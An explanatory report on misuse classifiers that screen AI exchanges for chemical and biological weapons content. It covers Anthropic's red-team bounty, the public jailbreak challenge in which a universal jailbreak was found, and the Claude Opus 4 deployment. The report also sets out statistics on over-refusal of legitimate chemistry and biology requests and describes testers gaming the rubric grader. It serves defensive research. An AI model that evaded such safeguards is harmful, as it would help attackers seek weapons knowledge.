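# Deploying jailbreak-resistant misuse classifiers under cost and false-positive limits

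## What misuse classifiers do and what limits them

A misuse classifier is a model that scores exchanges between users and an AI system for a defined kind of harm, such as help with a chemical weapon, and blocks an exchange when the score is too high. It runs alongside the AI system that writes the answers or uses that system's internal computations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a research prototype in January 2025 and began using classifiers on a commercial model that May. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, introduced its own version in July. By the autumn of 2026, both companies were using classifiers to screen requests about biology and cybersecurity. Few other subjects get the same screening, largely because every classifier adds delay, uses computing power, and turns away some people with legitimate questions.

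### Refusal training and jailbreaks

A large language model, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, writes its answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train the model to be helpful and, through refusal training, to decline harmful requests. Claude's refusal training covers the production of biological and chemical weapons, among other things. Researchers often also keep a helpful-only model, which has no refusal training or classifiers, to see how much an attacker could get without these safeguards.

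Refusal training stops many people who ask plainly, but it does much worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Anthropic's approach, tested a large set of machine-generated jailbreak prompts on a Claude model. With refusal training alone, the model blocked 14% of them. Adding classifiers raised the blocked share to over 95%. The researchers had already removed prompts that failed on a helpful-only model, so these rates apply to working attacks, not to everything an amateur might try.

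Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which Sharma and colleagues define as prompting approaches that reliably get past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draw out detailed, specific answers. A jailbreak that extracts a single fact gives little help to someone who faces a long technical project. Sharma and colleagues reason that a novice cannot tell a correct protocol from a wrong one, so the answers have to be dependable without checking, and that a gap at any of the project's many steps may end it. A universal jailbreak meets both needs because it in effect removes the model's safeguards.

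In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues tried more refusal training on successful attacks, but what the model learned did not carry over well, for instance from ordinary text to code. They also found that classifiers built from a Claude model with ordinary safety training performed worse than those built from the raw pretrained model, which is a reason to keep refusal and classification separate. They guess that safety training leaves a model with broad habits, such as treating all talk of explosives as harmful, while a classifier has to learn a narrower distinction.

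A separate classifier is also easier to replace, because the model itself doesn't need retraining. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that training a new classifier against a newly found jailbreak takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes another one or two hours, although getting it into production can take days. A separate classifier also gives attackers a second obstacle, because they must get the model to answer and get both the prompt and the answer past the classifier.

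OpenAI makes a different criticism of refusals in its GPT-5 documentation, arguing that a yes-or-no decision works badly for dual-use requests, which have legitimate uses but could also help someone cause harm. For example, a general answer to a biology question may be safe where a detailed one is not. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 towards what it calls safe-completions, which give as much help as the safety policy allows. A blocking classifier brings back the yes-or-no decision because it can stop an answer but cannot write a more cautious one.

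### The path of a request

Suppose a student asks Claude how a nerve agent affects the body. In Sharma and colleagues' design, the question first goes to an input classifier, which reads only the prompt. This classifier is a language model, and in the practical version of the system it is smaller than the model it protects. Software inserts the student's question into a fixed set of instructions that ends with an unfinished verdict on whether the dialogue was harmful. The classifier predicts how the verdict continues, and the probability it assigns to the harmful ending is the score.

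A constitution, which is a written list of permitted and forbidden content, defines what counts as harmful, and the developers generate the classifier's training data from it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the work, gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. When Sharma and colleagues left out the training data generated from the permitted content, robustness fell by over 40% at the same limits on false alarms, because the classifier was worse at telling harmless chemistry from harmful.

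If the prompt passes, Claude begins to answer, and after each token an output classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. If an estimate is above the cut-off, the system stops the answer there. Because the output classifier processes only the answer, it can misjudge answers whose meaning depends on the question. Anthropic's later systems therefore use an exchange classifier, which processes the answer together with its prompt.

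The student's question would probably go through. When a classifier blocks a question, what happens next depends on the product. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, the text stops, possibly after a few words, and the program receives a notice that gives refusal as the reason, along with a policy category and a short explanation. The notice arrives as a successful response, so a company that monitors only for errors will not see it. The programmer then has to remove or rephrase the refused turn, or clear the conversation, because continuing without doing so brings more refusals. Another option is a fallback, in which a different Claude model answers. When Claude itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text.

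After a block, people using the chat application see an error message. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, a help page for one of the guarded models, suggests rewording the message or switching to an older model for the rest of the conversation, and points researchers to an access scheme for vetted users. The page acknowledges that the filters sometimes flag normal content. The classifiers also react to harmless encoded data, including the identifiers that version-control software produces, so they affect programmers as well as biologists. The companion page for developers, Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, recommends logging each block to identify patterns of false positives.

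### Setting the threshold

A misuse classifier gives each request a score, and the system acts when the score reaches a threshold the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, which are called false positives. No threshold can eliminate both missed attacks and false positives, because some harmless requests score as high as some harmful ones.

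In biology and chemistry, legitimate requests can look much like harmful ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an announcement about one of the company's most capable models, points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they hope to protect people against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work in which scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom. People with harmful intentions also have good reason to imitate requests from projects like these.

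Developers tend to set a limit on false positives first, then get what protection they can within it. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and, among those that met limits on three sets of test requests, chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks. The false-positive rate could be at most 5% on single-turn requests from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Compared with the unguarded model, it could rise by at most half a percentage point on multi-turn WildChat conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal. In the successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calibrated most of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The very first prototype, which prioritized robustness, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, which made it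 commercially unviable.

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more misuse but also flags more harmless requests, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better classifier, and even retraining can reduce one while increasing the other. When Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks in 2025, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

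Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, including a deliberate safety margin of requests that were very likely benign, because the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months. In August 2026, after rewriting the constitution and retraining the classifier, the company reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in its tests. It also reported that the new classifier still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no rate of missed attacks, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the reduction came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a smaller safety margin.

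### Latency, compute and false positives

Latency, the extra time a user waits, is one of three factors that decide whether a company can run a classifier on all its traffic. People expect an answer to appear as the model writes it, so any check has to fit into that stream.

The cautious way is to hold text back until the check is complete. Amazon's cloud service does this by default when customers switch on its content filters. The filter collects one or more chunks of the answer and scans them before passing them on, which adds delay but improves accuracy, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. Customers can choose an asynchronous mode instead. OpenAI may hold back answers for users who appear to be breaking its policies, and if the extra check fails, the user sees no text at all. OpenAI tells ordinary users in *Additional safety checks for biological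 and cybersecurity requests* that such a check can slow an answer and that a notice about one does not in itself mean they have violated anything.

The other way is to stream the answer and cut it off when the score crosses the threshold. Anthropic's streaming classifiers work like this, and OpenAI also warns some business customers that a block may arrive in the middle of a streamed answer. The user waits less, but text already on the screen cannot be recalled. Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts and cut off each one the output classifier caught at the token where it fired. A language model acting as judge found harmful information in 117 of the cut answers, 1.17% of the attempts. The researchers also chose a less accurate design for the output classifier than for the one they used on prompts, because it made token-by-token streaming simpler to build.

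A classifier made from a language model also adds compute, because it has to process every token it checks. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, Sharma and colleagues found an average of about 19,300 input tokens and 607 answer tokens, so the input classifier read about 97% of the tokens the two classifiers processed. Together, the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. This increase applies even to conversations about holiday plans, although the system exists to catch questions about chemical weapons. Later designs reduced the added cost by running a check that uses very little compute on every exchange and a more demanding one only on suspicious exchanges.

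Offline monitoring avoids most of these pressures because it classifies exchanges after the user has received the answer. Anthropic notes that it can outperform real-time classifiers because nobody is waiting for the result. It can detect a jailbreak in use, but too late to withhold the answer that revealed it.

False positives are the third drawback, and they are connected to the second. Sharma and colleagues found that, at a fixed level of robustness, larger classifiers generally blocked fewer harmless chemistry questions. A developer can therefore lower the false-positive rate by using more compute, until the compute becomes too expensive. The false-positive rate also depends on which weapons the classifier covers. The version that raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points covered only chemical weapons. The same method with a constitution for chemical, biological,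 radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on that traffic.

### Who gets blocked

Developers usually report a flag rate, the share of all traffic that a classifier blocks, rightly or wrongly. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that it blocks. If m is the share of exchanges that are real misuse, d the share of misuse the classifier detects and a the false-positive rate, then

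flag rate = m × d + (1 − m) × a.

When misuse is very rare, the first term is close to zero and the two rates are nearly equal. But both are then averages over everyone, and most people never ask about anything near the boundary.

The average increase in refusals can greatly understate how often the classifiers block chemistry questions. The 0.38-point rise came from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic did not find it statistically significant. Among chemistry-related conversations from WildChat, Claude itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the general figure. On exam questions, the rate rose with difficulty, from 1.5% for the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to 26.05% for those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, and chemists are the people most likely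 to ask questions like those in GPQA.

Cunningham and colleagues later measured a flag rate of 0.05% for a CBRN system in shadow deployment, which means running a classifier on real traffic and recording its verdicts without acting on them. Even a rate this low could seriously affect a minority of users. If biology made up 1% of traffic and all the flags fell there, 5% of biology requests would fail.

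The table applies the two published rates to a hypothetical 10 million exchanges, assuming that one in a million is real misuse and that the classifier catches all of it. The misuse share is only illustrative. The two rates are also only loosely comparable, because 0.38% is a share of conversations and 0.05% is a share of queries.

| Illustrative case | Flag rate 0.05% | Flag rate 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
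| Blocks in 10 million exchanges | 5,000 | 38,000 |
| Blocks that are right, at most | 10 | 10 |
| Share of blocks that are right, at most | 1 in 500 | 1 in 3,800 |
| Chance of at least one block in a session of 200 exchanges | 9.5% | 53% |

Even with perfect detection, at least 499 of every 500 blocks at the lower rate would hit innocent users. The classifier is still useful, because interrupting a homework question does little harm compared with giving someone serious help with a weapon. But one block is very weak evidence against the user who triggered it, and if a company banned users on that basis, almost all of those it banned would be innocent.

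The last row takes the chance that a single exchange passes, 0.9995 at the lower rate, raises it to the power of 200 and subtracts the result from one. This calculation assumes that flags are independent, but they cluster, because someone who works on viruses will ask many questions about them in one session. Product rules can add to the clustering. OpenAI explains in a June 2026 help page that many risky-looking requests from one account can lead to temporary checks on every request it makes to certain models, whatever the subject. For the same average rate, clustering leaves most sessions with less than a 9.5% chance of a block and a few with a higher chance. A chemist who asked twenty questions, each with the 3.4% chance of an extra block found on the WildChat conversations, would have about an even chance of at least one extra block.

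### Why CBRN weapons came first

Given these limits, a developer has to choose which misuse to target, and CBRN weapons were the natural first choice because the possible harm is extreme and the forbidden material is narrow. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to what its models can do, Anthropic reasons that a model able to help people with basic technical training build such weapons could greatly increase the number of actors capable of that damage, with no clear reason to expect defences to improve in step. When Anthropic deployed its first production classifiers in May 2025, it aimed them at extended weapons work and excluded single facts that are commonly available. Few people have a legitimate need for the targeted material, and a company can vet those who do.

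Classifiers also suit the kind of attacker developers expect. Anthropic's threat model centres on novices who need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and each question is another chance to catch them. If a novice had an 80% chance of getting each answer past the classifier, and the chances were independent, they would get thirty answers in a row about once in 800 attempts. A universal jailbreak removes that independence, because a prompt that works for one question works for nearly all of them. This is why developers test against universal jailbreaks above all. Repeated chances to catch the attacker help much less when a single answer is enough to do the damage, and Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is lower against threats that need only a small amount of guidance.

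## The research prototype, 2024 to February 2025

Between 2024 and February 2025, Anthropic tested three classifier systems against jailbreaks. A prototype withstood invited human attackers but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A cheaper version that covered only chemical weapons was then tested on machine-generated attacks, and cut their success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic later opened a guarded model to the public for a week, and one participant found a universal jailbreak. No system combined the prototype's record against human attackers with the later version's low refusal rate.

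| | Prototype | Chemical-weapons version | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | CBRN weapons | Chemical weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | 183 active testers over two months | Machine-generated prompts | Anyone, for one week |
| Target questions | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | 4.4% of attempts succeeded | Four entrants answered all eight, one with a universal jailbreak |
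| Refusals on Claude.ai | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | No figure published |
| Added compute | High, no figure published | 23.7% | No figure published |

### From a constitution to training data

Sharma and colleagues first instructed an ordinary language model to act as the classifier and asked outside groups and individuals to attack it. They then switched to fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of one narrow task. This let them fix weaknesses as they found them, and a fine-tuned model needs less compute to do the same job.

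It also needs a great many labelled exchanges. Sharma and colleagues generated these from a constitution instead of using customers' conversations, and published the constitution for chemical weapons. The half that lists forbidden content is short. It covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the chemicals on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, and ways of evading the controls on buying chemicals from Schedules 1 and 2.

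The list of permitted content is much longer. It includes harmless chemistry, such as common medications, baking and batteries, and unrelated subjects, such as gardening and making a sandwich. It also includes phishing scams, counterfeit money and other crimes that don't involve chemical weapons. The classifier is meant to block only chemical weapons content, so Claude's refusal training handles requests about these other crimes.

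Some of the permitted entries seem to be deliberate near-misses. For example, the forbidden half includes release systems for a weapon, while the permitted half includes release systems for a computer program. A classifier trained on both has to learn more than a list of suspicious words. When Sharma and colleagues removed any one of the three kinds of permitted content, performance fell, especially for the output classifier. In early experiments they could also reduce false positives by adding the subjects a classifier had wrongly blocked to the permitted half and retraining.

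Once the constitution is written, a helpful-only model generates questions that span the constitution's categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses or goes off topic, so another language model filters out the refusals. Otherwise the classifier would be trained on refusals labelled as harmful answers.

The next step, augmentation, creates more examples by rewriting existing ones. Language models translate and paraphrase the text, vary the instructions around it and recast it in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes. The meaning stays the same, so the label does too. Sharma and colleagues also added harmless exchanges to limit false positives. For the later version, these came from contractors. More training data made the classifiers substantially more robust, and more kinds of rewriting also generally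 helped.

For the prototype, a language model also invented new attacks from descriptions of known ones. Training on attacks that drew a harmful answer to some other question made the classifiers worse, and training on every apparent success made them refuse too much. Sharma and colleagues therefore kept only the attacks that extracted an answer to the original question, and balanced them with about as many innocent questions on the same subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, the attacks and innocent questions made up less than 2% of the training examples. The chemical-weapons version left them out because the supposedly innocent questions came too close to the forbidden categories.

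### Training the two classifiers

The input classifier reads the prompt and generates a verdict on it. It is also trained to block prompts that try to set up coded communication with the model, whatever the code conceals. This compensates for the output classifier not seeing the prompt, but it leads to some refusals of harmless encoded text.

The output classifier has a harder task, because it has to judge answers that Claude has not finished writing. Each training example has a single label *y* for the whole answer, 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. The classifier, however, has to give a probability after every token. Sharma and colleagues therefore add a value head, a small layer that converts the language model's internal state at each token into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the classifier to minimise

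loss = λ × L_text + Σ L_label(*y*, p_t), with the sum taken over every token position *t*.

Here p_t is the estimated probability, at token *t*, that the complete answer is harmful. L_label is the penalty for a wrong estimate. It equals −log(p_t) for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p_t) for a harmless one, so it grows steeply when the classifier is confident and wrong. L_text is the usual penalty for failing to predict the next token of text. It helps preserve the model's general language ability during training, and λ sets its weight.

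Because the loss sums over every token, it penalizes the classifier at each token where its estimate differs from the final label. A harmful answer may begin with a few harmless sentences, and the loss favors a classifier that can predict early that such an answer will become harmful.

There were two candidates for p_t: the score at the current token, or the highest score so far. The highest score matches how the system works in use, since it can't take back a decision to stop an answer. If three successive tokens score 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, the highest score so far runs 0.1, 0.7, 0.7. But training on the maximum passes the whole correction through one token, which can make the process unstable. Sharma and colleagues blended the two:

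p_t = (1 − ω) × (score at *t*) + ω × (highest score up to *t*).

They began with ω at 0, where every token contributes separately, and raised it steadily to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. When ω is one half, the third token in the example has a p_t of 0.5, midway between 0.3 and 0.7.

The last step is to choose the thresholds using benign traffic. The prototype and the chemical-weapons version used very different thresholds, which accounts for part of the gap between their refusal rates.

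### Grading answers against an unguarded model

A model may appear to comply with a jailbreak but give an answer too vague to use, so testers need a rule for how good an answer must be for the jailbreak to count as successful. Sharma and colleagues compare each answer with the one a helpful-only model gives when asked the question plainly, a method they call rubric grading.

To build a rubric, the researchers first collect five answers from the helpful-only model. A language model lists the specific points in each answer, such as a temperature, a duration or a piece of equipment, then merges the lists and keeps the points that most of the answers share. For a question about baking sourdough, the rubric might include the ratio of water to flour and the oven temperature, but not advice about washing hands. If an answer is disguised, the grader converts it into plain English before counting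 how many of the rubric's points it covers.

Even unguarded answers typically cover only about two-thirds of the points on the combined list, so answers are scored relative to the unguarded average. Suppose the list has 12 points and the unguarded answers average 8. In the prototype's test, an answer succeeded if it scored at least half of that average, or 4 points. In the automated test of the chemical-weapons version, a quarter was enough, with a minimum of 2 points, but another language model also had to confirm that the text answered the original question, a check the prototype's test lacked.

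The rubric compares answers with those of the unguarded, helpful-only model and doesn't test whether the instructions would work in a laboratory. If that model repeats a mistake in most of its answers, the rubric will reward the mistake. A long, rambling answer can score points without being very useful, and a short one can fail even if it supplies the single fact an attacker lacks. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their grading had trouble separating harmless knowledge from practical help, and that it may have erred in both directions.

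### The prototype against invited testers

The prototype's constitution covered CBRN weapons. Anthropic built both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they were guarding, which largely explains the cost. Anthropic recruited attackers through HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for people who report security flaws. About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405, including university professors, experienced jailbreakers and newcomers.

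Many of the 405 did little or nothing. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. The often-quoted figure of over 3,000 hours is the lower end of a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. The central estimate was 4,720 hours, an average of about 26 per active tester. The researchers divided the usage logs into time slots and counted each slot in which a tester sent a query. They chose the slot length so that the totals matched the hours reported by 69 testers, who may have overstated them.

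The testers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many answers passed. Anthropic paid $95,000 in all. It told the testers how the system was built. For most of the programme, it also told them which answers had passed, which a real attacker would not be told, and let them resubmit once.

Anthropic received 113 reports and analysed 85, excluding those that were inapplicable, off-topic or replaced by a resubmission. None contained answers to all ten questions with half the detail of the unguarded model's answers, and nine contained answers to more than six at that level. No report had more than five answers with detail similar to the unguarded model's, and the most successful tester got six across all their reports. Only four reports contained an answer to the hardest question, while over 30 contained an answer to the easiest.

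One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it resulted from a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues reasonably did not count it against the classifiers, although the text would have been just as useful to a real attacker.

Many of the high scores came from exploiting the rubric, with vague questions and long answers that collected points without giving usable instructions. The researchers saw signs of this when they replayed a 10% sample of the testers' prompts. The helpful-only model gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of them, probably because the testers had changed the meaning of the questions so much. The rate was 14% with refusal training, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. On these prompts, the input classifier prevented most of the harmful answers,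 and the output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the rest.

The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak therefore means that no report obtained all ten answers with at least half of the unguarded model's detail. That test is stricter than the researchers' own definition, which requires answers to only the vast majority of questions. Someone who thought seven out of ten answers at half detail were enough to help a weapons project could argue that nine reports came close. Sharma and colleagues reply that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest, and the results at full detail support this.

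The claim also doesn't exclude partial successes, since testers did extract some harmful information, and it doesn't rule out the existence of a universal jailbreak. Payment began once an answer had half the detail an unguarded model would give, so testers had little reason to improve it further. Refusing 44% of ordinary traffic also made the system harder to jailbreak, but no commercial product could refuse that much. Anthropic later stated that its deployed protections do not aim to defend against non-universal jailbreaks.

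Sharma and colleagues also tried to estimate how much partial answers help an attacker. They imagined a project with a fixed number of steps, all of which must succeed, and assumed that an attacker completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. Based on their best tester, they gave the attacker a 60% chance of full detail and a 40% chance of half detail, so the chance of completing a step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from about 7.7% without classifiers to about two in a million with them. In the researchers' simulation, the median reduction was around 100,000-fold.

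This result depends heavily on the attacker having only one try at each step. If they can notice a failure and try once more, the chance of completing a step rises to 0.9975 without classifiers and about 0.947 with them, and the chance of finishing all 50 steps rises to about 88% and 6.6%, respectively. The classifiers then reduce the chance of success about 13-fold, which is still worthwhile but far less than 100,000-fold. Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative and note that people can often recover from mistakes by asking again.

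### The chemical-weapons version

To make a version that a company could deploy, Sharma and colleagues narrowed the subject to chemical weapons and greatly expanded the part of the constitution that describes permitted content. They reset the thresholds, added more kinds of augmentation, and built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, to guard the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

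The researchers tested this version with machine-generated jailbreaks rather than human testers. The jailbreaks combined published techniques, ideas from internal testing and transformations of the text, and were aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded against Claude from 86% to 4.4%. No single transformation got answers to all ten questions.

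The size of the test set is unclear. Anthropic's announcement describes 10,000 synthetic prompts, but Sharma and colleagues report the improvement on held-out attempts, meaning attacks of kinds absent from the training augmentations, and their held-out set contains 5,681. They also used their jailbreak dataset to choose the thresholds, which may have slightly inflated the improvement if the same prompts were also used in the test.

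The 4.4% figure is an average over a fixed collection of attacks, not the chance that a determined person gets through. Someone with enough time can abandon the methods that fail and refine the ones that work, but a fixed collection does not adapt. The test is better suited to comparing defences with each other. The fine-tuned classifiers blocked more jailbreaks, added fewer refusals and cost less to run than three versions of a larger model that was prompted but not fine-tuned for the task, including one given 32 worked examples.

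The increase in refusals, about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, was not statistically significant. This doesn't suggest that the true increase might be zero, because a classifier can only add refusals. The sample is too small to measure the effect precisely. If both systems handled the same conversations, a count of 19 is compatible with a true increase of about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

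The 0.38% figure is also an increase over Claude's own refusals, although Cunningham and colleagues later cite it as the refusal rate on production traffic. The classifiers may have flagged more than 0.38% of conversations, since the figure excludes any that Claude would have refused anyway.

Sharma and colleagues estimated the 23.7% increase in compute from the average length of a sample of exchanges and Anthropic's public prices for models of each size. They assumed that the system could store and reuse the classifier's fixed instructions. For simplicity, they also assumed that the output classifier read each answer once at the end, not token by token.

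Neither number applies to a system with the prototype's scope. With the prototype's CBRN constitution, the improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. This version resisted the testers' old prompts better than the prototype had, but the testers had designed those prompts to beat the prototype and never had the chance to adapt to the new system.

### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers for chemical weapons content. The challenge had eight levels with one question each, and an automatic grader showed participants whether each answer contained enough detail. Two days in, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

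Nobody passed all eight in the first five days. Four entrants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged the team's method a universal jailbreak. A second entrant's method was borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and the prompt for the last one had to include parts of the answer. The other two got answers to every question, but not with a single method that met the contest's definition. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

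A total of 13,960 users tried the challenge, sending more than 800,000 chats and spending over 10,000 hours on it. The main text of Anthropic's announcement describes only 339 jailbreakers attempting to break the system, with more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. A footnote explains that these figures cover only the participants who passed at least one question. Anthropic's later safeguards report correctly describes the 339 as the people who got past the classifiers on the first question.

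Four successes are 1.2% of the 339 participants who passed at least one level, but 0.03% of everyone who tried. The larger group spent well under an hour each on average, so it includes many people who tried for only a few minutes. The smaller group leaves out anyone who worked hard but never passed a level. The 339 are still the more useful base for estimating what skilled and persistent attackers can do.

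Anthropic estimates that the four successful entrants needed an average of 50 hours each, and at least 33. The prototype's active testers averaged 26 hours, so the prototype may have held up partly because people spent less time trying to break it. The comparison is rough, because the systems covered different subjects and some of the prototype's testers will have worked far longer than average.

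A method that worked on earlier questions did not simply carry over to the next. After seven answers, the last one still took at least three hours of active work, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. In its safeguards report, Anthropic gives the average rubric scores of the answers that passed and of a helpful-only model's answers. The table converts the jailbreak scores and the pass marks into percentages of the helpful-only average:

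| Question | Passing jailbreaks, share of helpful-only score | Pass mark, share of helpful-only score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 59% |
| 2 | 109% | 91% |
| 3 | 70% | 65% |
| 4 | 75% | 73% |
| 5 | 59% | 58% |
| 6 | 63% | 42% |
| 7 | 65% | 62% |
| 8 | 69% | 69% |

Across the eight questions, the jailbreaks' score was about 69% of the helpful-only score. Anthropic says the unguarded model scored consistently much higher, but the jailbreaks did slightly better on the second question. The pass marks ranged from 42% of the helpful-only average on the sixth question to 91% on the second.

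Anthropic takes the gap as evidence that many jailbreaks make the model less capable. It also recognises a simpler explanation, that participants moved on as soon as they passed. The scores fit this well, since on six of the eight questions the jailbreaks' average is within a quarter of a rubric point of the pass mark. Participants had another level to reach, so the table may understate how much they could have extracted.

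The grader mistakenly refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic later calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run. Most participants who got a refusal submitted again, so these errors probably had little effect on who finished.

Two features of the challenge made attacks easier than they would be in practice. Participants could ask a grader to check their answers, while a real attacker can check an answer only by acting on it, which takes far longer. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a product, it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and retrain the classifiers against what it found.

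In other ways, a real attacker might have an easier time than the contestants did. Contestants had a week, while someone planning a weapon might have months. The 50 hours is also the time it took to discover a jailbreak, and a person who receives a finished one avoids most of that work. Anthropic's production classifiers were smaller than those in the challenge and had a lower target for false positives, so Anthropic warned that they might be less robust. Cunningham and colleagues later found weaknesses that came from judging the prompt and the answer separately, as both the prototype and the chemical-weapons version did.

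## The first production deployment, May 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed under a stricter set of protections that included improved misuse classifiers. The classifiers were smaller than those the public had attacked in February, had a stricter limit on false positives and covered different weapons. Anthropic also published its reasons for thinking the safeguards were good enough. Those reasons depend partly on tests of the classifiers and partly on assumptions about how an amateur would try to build a weapon.

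Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain, make or use CBRN weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached that point, so it applied the protections as a precaution. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on related tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model of the same generation, did not get the improved classifiers.

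### From the paper to the product

At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the ASL-3 threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic was still considering whether to add some of the others. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for starting with biology. A virus can spread far beyond the people first attacked. Cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have also made materials less of an obstacle, so knowledge is now a larger share of what an attacker lacks.

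This choice makes the public challenge in February weaker evidence for the launch system. The challenge tested classifiers for chemical weapons, so its results provide some evidence about the method, but they did not directly measure how well the launch system recognised dangerous biology.

The target was narrow even within biology. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, published in TIME, Perrigo quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying of bioweapons that might kill people but would not cause a pandemic, "We're not trying to block every single one of those misuses." The production constitution reflected the difficulty of drawing such a line. The published constitution for chemical weapons had forbidden and permitted categories, while the production version had a third for uses that could be legitimate but were also relevant to the threats Anthropic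 had in mind.

Anthropic warned that the production classifiers might be less robust because of their size and their target for false positives, but it published neither figure. Cunningham and colleagues give the closest description, of a system they tested and call the last-generation system. Its input classifier was a fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its output classifier was a smaller internal model. The system was probably close to the one launched because it guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic used for testing just before the launch, but its constitution covered all CBRN weapons.

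People attacking this system sent 695,000 queries and found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and testers reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each one. The four successful entrants in February had needed an estimated 50 hours on average. The shorter time fits Anthropic's warning, but smaller classifiers may not be the reason, because the questions and pass marks differed and testers had by then had more practice against classifiers.

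The gain from the stricter target is also hard to measure. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it said it had cut false positives tenfold since first describing the classifiers and by half since launching Opus 4. These figures imply a fivefold cut between the first description and the Opus 4 launch, but Anthropic did not state the starting rate. The rate at launch would have been about 0.08% if the starting rate was the chemical-weapons version's 0.38%, or about 0.35% if it was the broader CBRN version's 1.74%.

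Anthropic reported "moderate compute overhead" from tests before production but gave no figure. The 23.7% overhead measured for the chemical-weapons version does not indicate the overhead on Opus 4, because a classifier of a given size adds proportionally less when the model it guards needs more compute to run.

### The argument for release

The Responsible Scaling Policy requires safeguards that make a model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its dangerous capability. Anthropic interpreted this to mean identifying the most likely ways AI could help individuals get and use CBRN weapons, then creating significant obstacles to them. It declined to set a numerical target because nobody has the real-world statistics needed to calculate the risk.

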